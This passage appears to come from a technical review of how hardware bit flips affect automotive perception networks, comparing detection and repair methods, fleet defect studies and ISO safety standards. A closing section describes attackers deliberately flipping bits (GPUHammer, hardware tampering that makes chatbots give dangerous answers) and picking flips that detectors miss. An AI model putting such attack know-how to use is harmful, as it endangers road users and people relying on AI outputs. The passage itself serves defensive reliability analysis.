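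Geissler and colleagues tested both methods and three of their own. Backflip uses the size of a value to estimate which bit flipped. It sets values between T_up and 2 × T_up to T_up, values between 2 × T_up and 2^64 × T_up to 2, and values above that to 0. FmapRescale compresses excessive values linearly back into the normal range. FmapAvg replaces them with the average of the layer's undamaged feature maps at the same position.

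### Detection results and what "false positive" means

Geissler and colleagues ran three image classifiers in 32-bit floating point on 1,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the bounds from 143,000 training images. All the lower bounds were zero, and the upper bounds ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and 65 to 170 in AlexNet.

To test detection, they injected one fault per image into any of the 32 bits, without repairing anything, and repeated a set of 10,000 injections ten times. They counted a silent error when a fault changed a correct label to a wrong one without producing an infinite or invalid number. Recall, or the detector's coverage, is the share of silent errors that raised an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that came with a silent error, excluding runs with infinite or invalid numbers.

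| Network and faulty value | Silent errors | Alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weight | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| ResNet-50, activation | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16, weight | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| VGG-16, activation | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet, weight | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| AlexNet, activation | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.913 | 0.994 |

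The coverage is excellent, but the precision figures do not measure false alarms on healthy hardware. Of 10,000 activation faults in VGG-16, about 200 raised an alarm. Roughly 156 of these caused a silent error, 10 produced an infinite or invalid number, and 34 left the label correct. The paper counts those 34 as false positives, although each was a response to a real but harmless fault.

At the fault rate of 1,000 FIT used in earlier examples, the detector would raise an alarm for a harmless fault of this kind about once in 300 million hours, and that alarm would still be useful if the fault were permanent. Any alarms frequent enough to be a nuisance would come from fault-free frames.

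### What 1,000 clean images can show

When Geissler and colleagues ran the test images without faults, no value exceeded a bound, so accuracy was the same with and without protection. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms in 1,000 images is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 324 an hour at 30 frames a second.

This sum treats the frames as independent, but consecutive video frames are similar. If low sun pushes an activation above its bound, it will probably do so in every frame until the car turns. A ten-second episode would cause 300 alarms, so 324 alarms an hour could mean roughly one episode an hour. This similarity also makes video less informative as test data, since 1,000 consecutive frames cover only 33 seconds of one scene. Independence is more plausible for the ImageNet photographs because they are separate images, but they are not a sample of what a car's camera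 sees.

The number of images used to set the bounds gives another estimate of the alarm rate. If a new image comes from the same source as the 143,000 training images, each of the 143,001 images is equally likely to produce a given layer's highest activation, so the new image has a one in 143,001 chance of exceeding the old maximum. At 30 frames a second, that is about 0.76 alarms an hour for each monitored layer, or at most 38 an hour for a network with 50 monitored layers. This is well below 324, but it assumes that the road looks like the training set.

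### Mitigation results

In a second campaign, Geissler and colleagues repaired the values. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, which made silent errors about four times as common as in the detection tests. For weights, they drew 500 fault configurations and ran all 1,000 images with each. For activations, they drew a new fault for every image in 100 passes through the set, 100,000 faults in all. They repeated the tests with ten faults at once. In the unprotected networks, these spoiled the results for at least 50% of the images when the faults were in weights and at least 32% when they were in activations.

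| Method | Silent errors with weight faults | Silent errors with activation faults |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper and Backflip | About 1% or less, a reduction of more than 50 times | Below 0.5%, a reduction of more than 38 times |
| FmapAvg | About 1% or less | Less effective when there were many faults |
| Ranger | Much weaker protection, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | Very effective except in AlexNet |
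| FmapRescale | Better than Ranger but worse than the others | Weakest |

The weight campaign contains 500,000 inferences but only 500 independently drawn fault configurations. A residual error rate of 1% could come from five configurations that each cause an error on every image, so the rate is less precise than it would be if all 500,000 inferences were independent.

Range restriction was less effective against infinite and invalid numbers. With one fault, these appeared in about 0.3% of ResNet-50's inferences and 3% of VGG-16's and AlexNet's, and the protections barely changed these rates. One reason is that comparing an invalid number with a bound always gives "false", so the number passes through the formula unchanged. Clipper therefore left VGG-16 and AlexNet with more detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) than silent ones. The researchers assume that after a DUE, a car can repeat the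 inference or switch to a backup system.

They also retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images from MIOVision and counted an error as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, such as classifying a pedestrian as a car or as background. Up to 41% of the silent errors from weight faults and 78% of those from activation faults were critical. Weight faults most often produced "car", while activation faults most often produced "background". Clipper and Backflip removed more than 99% of the most common critical confusion caused by weight faults and more than 91% of that caused by activation faults.

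The paper gives no running times, because they would depend too much on the software. In PyTorch, Ranger needs one built-in operation and Clipper needs three.

### Range restriction in transformers

Syed and colleagues extended clipping to transformer-based detectors. Ordinary range restriction checks only the activation functions, but a bad value in an attention layer can spread across the image before it reaches an activation function. Their Global Clipper also checks the linear layers inside the attention blocks, and it sets infinite and invalid numbers to zero.

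In DINO-DETR, the share of inferences with faulty detections fell to nearly 0% for activation faults and below about 3% for weight faults. On the KITTI street scenes, average precision under weight faults returned to its fault-free level. For Lite-DETR, the researchers had to combine clipping in the activation layers with Ranger in the linear ones, which reduced faulty detections under activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%.

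The paper gives little evidence from fault-free runs. It reports neither a false-alarm rate nor a measured running time, although it shows that checking two of the four linear layers in each attention block works about as well as checking all four. The recovered average precision suggests that clipping does little harm on ordinary images, since most of the injected faults would have had no effect even without clipping.

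The bounds came from 20% of the training images, which would be about 1,500 of KITTI's roughly 7,500 labelled images. By the same reasoning as for ImageNet, about one new frame in 1,500 would exceed a given upper bound, or 72 frames an hour. Each time, the clipper would set a correct value to zero.

### Checksums on convolutions

A checksum detects errors by calculating the same total in two ways. In the example below, two filters process two positions of an input, and each filter has two weights. The checksum filter is the sum of the two filters, so its weights are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1.

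| | Position 1 (inputs 4 and 2) | Position 2 (inputs 1 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A (weights 1 and 2) | 8 | 11 |
| Filter B (weights 3 and −1) | 10 | −2 |
| Sum of both outputs | 18 | 9 |
| Checksum filter (weights 4 and 1) | 18 | 9 |

If a bit flip turns the 11 into 75, the second column adds up to 73, while the checksum filter still gives 9. The check also catches a corrupted weight, because the engineer calculates the checksum filter before the network goes into service. It doesn't catch a corrupted input, which affects both calculations equally.

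Adding up the inputs as well closes this gap. The input sums are 4 + 1 = 5 and 2 + 5 = 7, and multiplying them by the checksum filter gives 4 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 27, the total of all four outputs. If the system adds up the inputs before storing them, the check also catches errors in storage. A single total can miss errors that cancel, such as one output 64 too high and another 64 too low.

Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, applied such checks to convolutions on Nvidia GPUs. Fast inference software made this harder by combining each convolution with the activation function that follows it. ReLU would turn the −2 in the example into 0 and the total into 29, so the check has to use the values before ReLU. The checksums also needed enough bits to prevent overflow.

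Hari and colleagues report that the checks detected all transient errors that would otherwise have corrupted a convolution's output. The checks made inference 6% to 23% slower, but throughput was still at least 1.6 times that of running everything twice. Older checksum schemes that also correct errors added more than 50% overhead for the matrix shapes common in these networks, so they chose to detect errors and repeat the calculation instead.

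Integer arithmetic is exact, so on fault-free hardware the two totals agree for every image. The method therefore needs no threshold learned from ordinary scenes and should raise no false alarms. It will still flag many harmless faults, because it checks only whether a sum changed, but such faults are rare enough that repeating the calculation adds almost no computing time.

Floating-point totals differ slightly because of rounding, so comparing them requires a tolerance, and the engineer then has to measure false alarms again. A tolerance can also save time. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (Malik, Suvizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method called ApproxABFT, which ignores small deviations, has 43% less overhead than conventional checksums.

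### Comparing successive video frames

Two consecutive video frames usually look alike, so an object detector should find nearly the same objects in both. *Detecting Errors in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Inter Frame Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Draghetti, dos Santos and colleagues, 2019) proposes flagging a possible error when the detections change but the pixels hardly do.

Valpreda, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *ERODE*, point out that the method's threshold for "hardly changed" must suit the surroundings. They expect changes in brightness, image noise and camera movement to cause false alarms. A sudden but real event could also cause one, because the correct output can change when the average pixel barely does. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van adds a box to the correct output but might fill only 50 by 150 pixels, or about 0.4% of a high-definition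 image.

ERODE, a method from Valpreda and colleagues, tracks each object and estimates its motion. It can withhold a new object until the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and when a known object disappears, it fills in the predicted position. They tested it by running a 16-bit detector, EfficientDet D0, on street videos and corrupting every second, third, fourth or fifth frame. They injected between 4.6 million and 58.7 million bit flips per setting, far more than a particle strike would cause.

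At the middle error rate, with every second frame corrupted, the unprotected detector lost about 40% of its precision. ERODE significantly reduced the losses. It used at most about 15,000 additions per image on average, while the detector itself used roughly 2.5 billion multiply-and-add operations.

The paper doesn't report what ERODE does to a completely fault-free video. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can remove real objects that the detector finds only intermittently, and that objects can stay on the list after leaving the scene. With their settings, an object could persist for up to ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. They used the fault-free detections as the reference, so the results can't show whether tracking corrects any of the network's ordinary mistakes, which would be a benefit on fault-free hardware.

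Frame comparison suits transient activation faults. But a corrupted weight can produce the same ghost object in every frame, and a filter that checks for consistency would eventually accept it.

### The gap between the top two scores

Because labels change most easily when the two highest scores are close together, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, use the gap between them as part of a two-stage check for permanent faults. The first stage adds up the values in each convolutional layer's output and raises an alarm if a sum exceeds

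threshold = mean + 6 × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from fault-free images. The second stage looks at the gap between the top two scores. If it is small, the system runs a few stored test images with known correct outputs, and a wrong answer on any of them reveals a fault.

The researchers injected 4,160 faults into the weights of ResNet-20, a small classifier, and used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. They repeatedly set the thresholds on 8,000 images and tested them on the other 2,000. The last column below is the number of test images multiplied by 5.525%, the share of fault-free inferences in which the gap was small enough to trigger the second stage.

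| Test images per trigger | Critical inferences caught | Dangerous faults caught | Extra inferences on fault-free hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 98.53% | 17.22% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 28% |
| 9 | 99.66% | 91.67% | 50% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

The first stage catches almost all critical inferences but only a sixth of the dangerous faults. A flip of the top exponent bit corrupts the output for many images, and such flips account for most critical inferences. The other dangerous faults each affect the output for only a few images.

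In faulty runs, the gap was small in 5.5% of inferences, about the same share as in fault-free runs. A small gap is therefore almost no help in telling whether a fault is present. It identifies images whose labels are easy to change, and only the test images reveal the fault. Running 21 test images each time the gap is small takes more computation than running the whole network twice, though a second run would read the same damaged weight and agree with the first. Running one test image every second would add only 3.3% to the computation at 30 frames a second and cover all 21 images in 21 seconds, but the car might act on a wrong answer in the meantime.

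For the first stage, Turco and colleagues call the false-alarm rate on fault-free inferences negligible because the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. If the sums followed a normal distribution, a given layer would exceed the threshold about once in a billion images. With no assumption about the distribution, the rate could be as high as 1 in 37. They don't report a count of fault-free alarms, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the actual rate.

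### Other checks on the output

Cano-Páez and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a small second network that classifies the main network's full set of output scores as sound or corrupted. This adds 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters, and the main network needs no retraining. Across five classifiers, the second network caught 91.5% to 95.4% of the misclassifications caused by faults in weights and biases.

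It also raised an alarm in 2.6% to 12.0% of the runs with correct labels. Half of these runs were fault-free and half contained a harmless fault, and the published rates combine the two. If fault-free frames caused alarms at the combined rate, a car would have between about 2,800 and 13,000 alarms an hour. The fault-free rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the combined rate.

The test also used only images that the fault-free network classified correctly. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 19% of ImageNet images, and its scores on those may look corrupted even on fault-free hardware. On the road, the second network would have to process them too.

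Turco's *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability* describes a check for segmentation networks that tests whether the area, position, symmetry and shape of the marked regions fall within thresholds recorded in advance. In tests on 68,000 pairs of a Cityscapes street image and a fault, the check flagged 99.05% of the critical cases and 1.83% of the others. As in the Geissler experiments, these false positives are runs with harmless faults, so the 1.83% isn't a false-alarm rate for fault-free driving.

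### Selective duplication

Running every calculation twice and comparing the results catches most transient faults but doubles the computation. Selective duplication repeats only the calculations in which a fault is most likely to change the output. According to Turco and colleagues, an earlier method duplicates the filters behind the most vulnerable feature maps and also repeats inferences whose top two scores are close. It covered up to 99.78% of critical inferences and added 20% to 90% overhead, depending on the network.

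Malik and colleagues use chips that combine an ordinary processor with programmable logic. The accelerator runs in the logic, and the processor repeats selected calculations when it is idle. When the results differ, a slower but exact model of the circuit starts from the last good saved state and restores the correct state.

To choose the calculations, they measured which products of weights and inputs were largest in LeNet-5, because faults in those products changed the label most often. Covering the top 30% of neurons detected at least 95% of the faults. Their method needed no additional logic, whereas full duplication in hardware would have required 2.0 to 2.25 times as much logic and raised power from 2.98 to 5.79 watts.

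On fault-free hardware, duplication doesn't change the network's accuracy, and identical integer calculations should always give the same result. The main drawback of duplication is the extra computation on every frame. Comparing floating-point results from two different processors would again need a tolerance.

### Error-correcting codes inside the weights

Error-correcting codes normally need extra memory for their check bits. Several methods avoid this by storing the check bits in parts of the weights that hardly affect the result, such as the lowest bit. Changing that bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight alters the value by about one part in ten million. In an 8-bit integer weight it causes a much larger relative change, so the engineer has to confirm that fault-free accuracy doesn't suffer.

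Lu and colleagues instead adjust the weights so that they satisfy known equations. In one version, the last row of a layer's weights is the negative of the sum of the other rows. With the two filters from the checksum example, the third filter would have weights −4 and −1. For inputs 4 and 2, the outputs are 8, 10 and −18, which sum to zero. Any other total means there is an error in the weights or the arithmetic. The software then searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the weights satisfy the equations again.

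In a network for handwritten digits, the method kept accuracy almost unchanged with up to 210 corrupted weights among the 200,704 in the first layer. This accuracy was close to that of the original fault-free network with unadjusted weights, so the equations seem to reduce accuracy very little. In a larger classifier, the method protected only the output layer, where it tolerated 210 errors among 5,120 weights.

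The published algorithm checks whether a total is exactly zero, but floating-point rounding would often make it nonzero. Lu and colleagues give no tolerance, false-alarm rate or running time, but they do say that the correction step requires more computation than ordinary codes do.

Raji and colleagues use a code that sets a weight to zero after a double error. It stores its check bits separately and leaves fault-free weights unchanged, but it needs 47.5% more chip area. They report that when one bit in ten had flipped, accuracy in LeNet was more than 300% higher than with ordinary error correction. At that rate, about 38% of 22-bit words (16 data bits and 6 check bits) would contain three or more flips, which the code can't handle reliably. They also ran tests limited to two flips per weight, which suit the method much better.

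### Fault-aware training

Engineers can also inject faults during training, so that the network learns weights that still work when some values are wrong. This method adds no checks or alarms, and a network of the same size runs just as fast. But the new weights affect every inference, including those on healthy hardware. Cano-Páez and colleagues warn that fault-aware training can reduce fault-free accuracy, uses a lot of energy for large networks, and can't protect a network that engineers have already trained and validated.

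Suppose, with invented numbers, that fault-aware training halves the share of critical faults from 1% to 0.5% but lowers fault-free accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. At 1,000 FIT, it would prevent five critical faults per billion hours but add about 108 wrong frames per hour on fault-free hardware. Most of those frames might be harmless, but the faults are so rare that even a tiny loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit. Showing that fault-aware training makes a network safer therefore requires measuring fault-free accuracy before and after, precisely enough to detect such small differences.

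### Bounds and thresholds in unusual scenes

Exact checksums and duplicated calculations work equally well in any scene because they compare two results for the same image. Range restriction, layer sums and score gaps depend on limits that engineers set using particular images. Geissler, Syed, Turco and their colleagues took their limits and their test images from the same datasets, so their experiments don't show how well those limits would work in thick fog or with the sun shining into the camera. The MIOVision test also used only images that the fault-free network had classified correctly, which tends to exclude unusual ones.

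Indirect evidence suggests that the limits may not hold. Geissler and colleagues state that the bounds depend on the dataset and affect the safety argument. Their highest bound for ResNet-50 was 45 on ImageNet but only 19 on MIOVision, although the weights differed as well as the images because the network had been retrained. Malik and colleagues say that engineers may have to choose again which calculations to protect if the inputs change. The score gap would probably trigger the test images more often at night, when the network is less certain. If it did so in 30% of frames, running five test images each time would increase the computation by 150%, and the computer might fall behind when the scene is difficult.

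The choice of repair matters when a fault-free value exceeds its bound. If an unusual scene produces an activation of 22 where the bound is 20, Ranger and Backflip reduce it to 20, but Clipper sets it to zero, which removes the layer's strongest response. Clipper could therefore cause errors in fault-free runs, even though it was among the best methods in the faulty runs. Backflip did equally well in the faulty runs and alters values slightly above the bound less than Clipper does, so it is a promising choice to test in unusual scenes.

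Engineers could also set the bounds higher. In the Geissler experiments, more than 99% of the silent errors from weight faults came from the top exponent bit, which turns typical weights into numbers around 10^37. A bound ten times as high would catch nearly all of these errors. For activation faults, the top exponent bit caused only 40% of the silent errors in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet. Flips in the other exponent bits can multiply a value by anything from 2 to 2^64, so a tenfold margin would miss some of the smaller errors. Higher bounds suit Clipper better than Ranger, because Ranger would leave corrupted values at up to ten times the normal maximum.

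To test this, an engineer could keep the bounds set on ordinary images and run fault-free footage of night, fog, snow and glare with and without the protection. Comparing the runs would show the false alarms and the lost or added objects in each condition. Injecting the same list of faults into the same footage would show whether coverage also drops. Short recordings from many separate drives would be more useful than one long recording, because neighbouring frames tend to exceed a bound together or not at all.

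## Evidence from hardware in service

In the experiments described so far, someone could work out the correct output. But a car on the road has no golden run for comparison, because its network processes each frame only once. If a fault removes a cyclist from the list of objects, the log shows a frame with no cyclist, just as it would if the network had missed the cyclist on fault-free hardware.

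The network also makes far more errors without a hardware fault than because of one, so an engineer who attributed every missed cyclist to the network's training would almost always be right but would never discover a fault.

A system can check stored data by comparing what it reads with what it wrote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* that this check hardly works for an instruction, because nothing records what its result should be. Operators can instead run a calculation with a known answer on the chip, repeat a calculation on other hardware, or wait until a wrong result causes a visible problem.

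Engineers could also produce a golden run afterwards. The car would store each frame with the network's output, and engineers would rerun the frame on a sound computer of the same type. An uncompressed high-definition frame takes about 6.2 megabytes, so storing every frame at 30 frames a second would take about 670 gigabytes an hour. If the car kept one frame in 1,000, a corrupted weight that spoiled the output for half of all frames for an hour would show up in about 54 of the 108 stored frames. A fault that affected only one frame would have a one in 1,000 chance of being recorded.

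### How data centres look for faulty processors

Data-centre companies own huge numbers of similar chips and can take them out of service for testing, so they can detect defects too rare for a small operator to notice. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes computed wrong results, and calls them "mercurial". A small change to a program can make a mercurial core far more or less reliable, because the defect may be in a part of the core that only certain instructions use.

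Wang and colleagues report that one machine at Meta occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files. Finding the cause of such an error can take months.

Meta has since tested its machines systematically. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two of the company's methods. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production, and Ripple runs tests alongside normal work. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge reports that Ripple would find 70% of the fleet's data corruptions within 15 days. Only Fleetscanner, which tests each machine about every six months, could find the rest. A defect of this kind that appears at a random time between two Fleetscanner tests can corrupt results for three months on average before anyone finds it.

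Published defect rates depend on the tests as well as on the chips, because even extensive testing misses some defective machines. *ITHICA* (2026), from Stanford and Google, turns ordinary programs into tests by adding checks on individual instructions. In a trial on more than 3,000 servers, these checks found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the test programs, according to the abstract as quoted by Semiconductor Engineering. If all these detections were genuine, the built-in checks found at most 72% of the defective servers (100 of every 139).

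### One million processors at Alibaba

Of the three companies' studies, the one by Wang and colleagues gives the most precise rates. It covers more than a million processors from one manufacturer, in 28 data centres. Over 32 months, Alibaba ran 633 test programs supplied by the manufacturer. Some of these repeat a single instruction, and others imitate whole applications. The manufacturer confirmed each processor that the study counted as faulty.

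| When the test took place | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| After system installation, before service | 2.306 |
| Regular tests in service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

The total is about one processor in 2,770, so tests on a fleet of one million would find about 361 faulty processors, 35 of them in service. The processors found faulty in service had passed the earlier tests, and some had also passed several rounds of regular tests. Their defects may have developed with age, or may always have been there but appeared only under certain conditions, such as high temperature.

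Most of the faulty processors were found at the third stage. One reason may be that testing began in January 2021, so processors deployed between 2017 and then would have missed the tests on delivery.

The researchers examined 27 faulty processors in detail. Nineteen of them calculated incorrectly. In the other eight, the defect affected the mechanisms that keep shared data consistent, so two cores could, for example, read different versions of the same data. About half of the 27 had only one defective core.

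In floating-point calculations, the defects tended to flip fraction bits rather than exponent bits. Tung and colleagues found the same tendency when they simulated permanent defects in a GPU. The resulting errors are small, so range restriction would usually miss them, although an exact check of the arithmetic could find them. A single small error seldom changes a network's output, but a defective multiplier may repeat the error thousands of times in one inference, and experiments that flip one bit per image don't show the combined effect.

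### The "one in a thousand" figure

About one processor in a thousand can suffer silent failures, according to *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a University of Athens group and Meta. The paper credits the figure to earlier reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba. In February 2026 the news site Infobae attributed the finding to the University of Athens, without naming a paper.

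The figure of one in a thousand is also a loose summary. Wang and colleagues quote Google as reporting a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, and Meta as reporting hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Both reports are compatible with one in a thousand, but they count faults per machine. Alibaba's rate is about a third of that and is per processor. A server often has two processors, so one faulty processor per 1,000 machines could mean one per 2,000 processors.

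Dimitris Gizopoulos, a member of the Athens group, explains on the blog Computer Architecture Today that "one in a thousand" is the proportion of defective chips, and that the number of corrupted results per hour or day is unknown. That number depends on how often a program uses the defective part and whether the defect is active at the time.

Suppose that one car in a thousand has a defective chip that corrupts a result once every 1,000 hours of driving. Averaged over all the cars, this is one corruption per million hours, or 1,000 FIT, the same as the fault rate assumed in earlier examples. If the chip instead corrupts a result every minute, the average is 60 million FIT, even though the share of defective chips is the same.

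The average also doesn't show which cars are at risk. Particle strikes can affect any car, but here 999 cars have no defect and one has the same problem repeatedly.

Chatzopoulos and colleagues combine simulated faults in the logic gates of five processor designs with defect rates from hundreds of thousands of processors that Meta tested over six years. They aim to estimate relative rates of silent errors that show which designs and units are most prone to them. They treat the results as an upper bound because their simulated bits stay stuck, whereas many real defects come and go.

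Floating-point units and vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, were expected to be large sources of silent errors. These units usually have little or no protection, and a wrong product goes into the program's data instead of crashing it. Faults in control circuits are more likely to cause a crash. A neural network running on a processor mostly does multiplications and additions in these vector units.

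### GPUs and AI accelerators

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that, for every type of computing chip in data centres, defective chips escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industrial targets allow. Gizopoulos notes reports of silent corruption in Nvidia's GPUs and in AI accelerators at Google and Meta, but gives no rates and expects manufacturers to keep them secret.

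Meta's 2024 paper on training its language model Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Six events in about 21 million GPU-hours is a rate of roughly 280 FIT, with a 95% confidence interval of about 100 to 600 FIT.

The count leaves out corruptions that nobody noticed, so it is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of the true rate. It also comes from training, in which GPUs constantly exchange results and one bad value can disrupt the whole run. The same error during inference might change one answer and have no further effect.

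### Why these rates do not transfer to cars

Even within Alibaba's fleet, the share of faulty processors ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 depending on the processor design, a factor of more than 110. Newer designs were not consistently better. All these chips came from one manufacturer and ran in buildings where Alibaba controls cooling and power, yet the fleet average doesn't predict the rate for another server processor in the same building, let alone for a different type of chip in a car.

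Unlike a server, a car's computer may start in freezing weather and run in summer heat, and temperature determines whether some defects appear. At 300 hours a year, it runs for 4,500 hours in 15 years, a total that a server reaches in about six months. Wear from use should therefore be slower, but daily heating and cooling could add stress that a server never undergoes, so the net effect could be in either direction.

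The effect of a defect also depends on the workload. Alibaba's test programs exercise many parts of a processor, whereas a perception network repeats the same few kinds of calculation for every frame. A defect in a multiplier the network uses could affect every frame, but a defect elsewhere in the chip may never affect it. To learn which case is typical, a car maker would have to run the network itself on many of its own chips and compare the outputs.

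Results can vary greatly with the setting, as data from home computers show. After a crash, the Firefox browser runs a memory test of at most three seconds. *Prohlížeč Firefox začal kontrolovat, jestli počítač nemá vadnou paměť* (Cnews.cz) reports that about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports in one week, or 5.3%, came from computers whose memory proved unstable. The test's developer considers this an underestimate. Some of these computers probably run their memory faster than its rated speed. Because computers with bad memory crash more often, the 5.3% share of crash reports doesn't mean that 5.3% of home computers have bad memory.

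### What case reports prove

A case report is most convincing when the faulty part survives and repeats its error, as happened in some cases at Alibaba. One storage application there kept reporting that its data did not match the checksums. After weeks of debugging, engineers found a processor on which an instruction used to calculate checksums sometimes gave a wrong result. The check had failed, which made the software repeat requests unnecessarily. A fault detector in a car could fail in the same way if it runs on the defective hardware.

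In each of Alibaba's examples, the error broke a rule that software could check, such as the rule that checksums must match. Errors in a perception network's output seldom break such a rule. If a fault makes the network miss a cyclist, the output still looks valid, because many streets have no cyclist.

Transient faults are harder to prove, as the litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars shows. In 2011 a NASA study for the US road-safety regulator found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings drivers reported, though it could not rule one out. In a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a fatal crash, the software expert Michael Barr testified that one flipped bit could stop a task in the throttle software and that the car's safeguards might not respond. The jury found Toyota liable, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages.

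Barr's theory describes one way a bit flip could have caused the crash, but it does not show that a flip occurred, because the memory involved loses its contents when the power goes off. In the hazard rate formula, such an analysis is evidence about c, the chance that a fault is critical, but not about the fault rate λ. The verdict doesn't show that a flip occurred either, since a jury can find a manufacturer liable without identifying a flipped bit.

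An Airbus case provides stronger but still indirect evidence. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in flight. A month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft, and it called for immediate changes to about 6,000 of them. Most were to return to an earlier version of the software. Changing the software doesn't reduce the number of particle strikes, so if the fix works, it makes the same strikes less harmful.

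The Toyota and Airbus systems ran conventional control software rather than neural networks, so these cases don't show how often a fault would make a perception network miss an object.

To trace a road accident to a hardware fault in a perception network, investigators would need the exact camera frames and the network's recorded outputs. They could then rerun the frames on sound hardware and on the car's own computer. A permanent defect might make the car's computer repeat the wrong output. After a transient fault in an activation, both computers would give the right output, so the recorded output would be the only evidence of the fault. A corrupted weight would probably leave no trace in the car's computer either, because the computer reloads its weights when it restarts. Without these records, a report that the car failed to detect a pedestrian isn't enough to tell a hardware fault from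 an ordinary mistake by the network.

Satellites could provide better evidence, since particles strike electronics more often in orbit than on the ground. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used a neural network to discard cloudy images before transmission to Earth. A satellite like this could occasionally send an image together with the network's output, and engineers could repeat the inference on the ground. If the satellite also logged memory upsets, they could count how many changed an output. A successful mission without such comparisons shows only that any corruption was too rare or too mild to disrupt the work. The rates would not apply directly to cars, because the particles in orbit differ from the neutrons that dominate at ground level.

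### When someone chooses the bit

People can also flip bits on purpose. Researchers at the University of Toronto flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory using an attack called GPUHammer, published in 2025. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that this reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. The danger is greatest where a GPU lacks error-correcting memory or runs with it switched off.

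In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (October 2026) reported on research into another form of tampering, in which attackers manipulate the hardware behind major AI models to make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. The research concerns chatbots, but a perception network's weights are also stored in memory.

A FIT rate, such as one from a neutron-beam test, describes random faults. Even if only 1% of random flips are critical, an attacker who knows the network can search for those flips, much as STAFI did in simulation, and raise c, the fraction of flips that are critical, towards 100%.

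The fault rate λ also loses its meaning for deliberate attacks. The number of particle strikes depends on the neutron flux and the chip, which can both be measured, whereas the number of attacks depends on who has access to the computer and what they hope to gain. That number may jump as soon as someone publishes a new method, so a million hours without an attack are poor evidence about the next million.

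Random faults tend to affect one car at a time. But cars with the same software version have the same weights, so a bit flip that is dangerous in one is dangerous in all of them. An attacker who could reach many cars might cause the same failure in each on the same day. A calculation that assumes independent faults would put the probability of such an event at practically zero.

A detector that catches 99% of critical errors from random bit flips still misses 1%, and an attacker can choose a flip from that 1%. The detector's coverage against such an attacker could be close to zero, even though the published coverage figure is correct for random flips.

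## How standards and safety cases use the two kinds of result

Before a car maker sells a car, it has to argue that the car's perception network is safe, usually in a safety case. This document breaks a broad claim of safety into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe what the evidence has to cover, and they treat a hardware fault and an inadequate network as separate problems.

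### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers first list hazards at the vehicle level, such as hard braking for no reason. They then rate each one by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could regain control. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest).

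For random hardware faults, the standard gives numerical targets at the upper three levels:

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which random hardware faults violate a safety goal | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |
| Share of the fault rate that is harmless or under control | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |

A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as that the car must not brake hard without cause. The FIT target applies to the whole system that has to meet that goal, so the camera, the computer and the brakes must share it. ISO 26262 also uses diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous faults that a safety mechanism such as error-correcting memory detects or controls. It defines low, medium and high coverage as 60%, 90% and 99%.

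ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, a field called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). If a network misses a cyclist against low sun, every circuit may have worked correctly, but the function was not good enough for the scene. Low sun is then a triggering condition. Engineers search for such conditions, test the car under them and estimate the risk from conditions they have not identified. The standard sets no universal limit comparable to 10 FIT, so the manufacturer must choose and justify an acceptable rate.

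Faulty runs mainly support the safety case under ISO 26262, because they show how many faults are critical and how many of those a protection mechanism catches. Fault-free runs on labelled scenes mainly support the safety case under ISO 21448.

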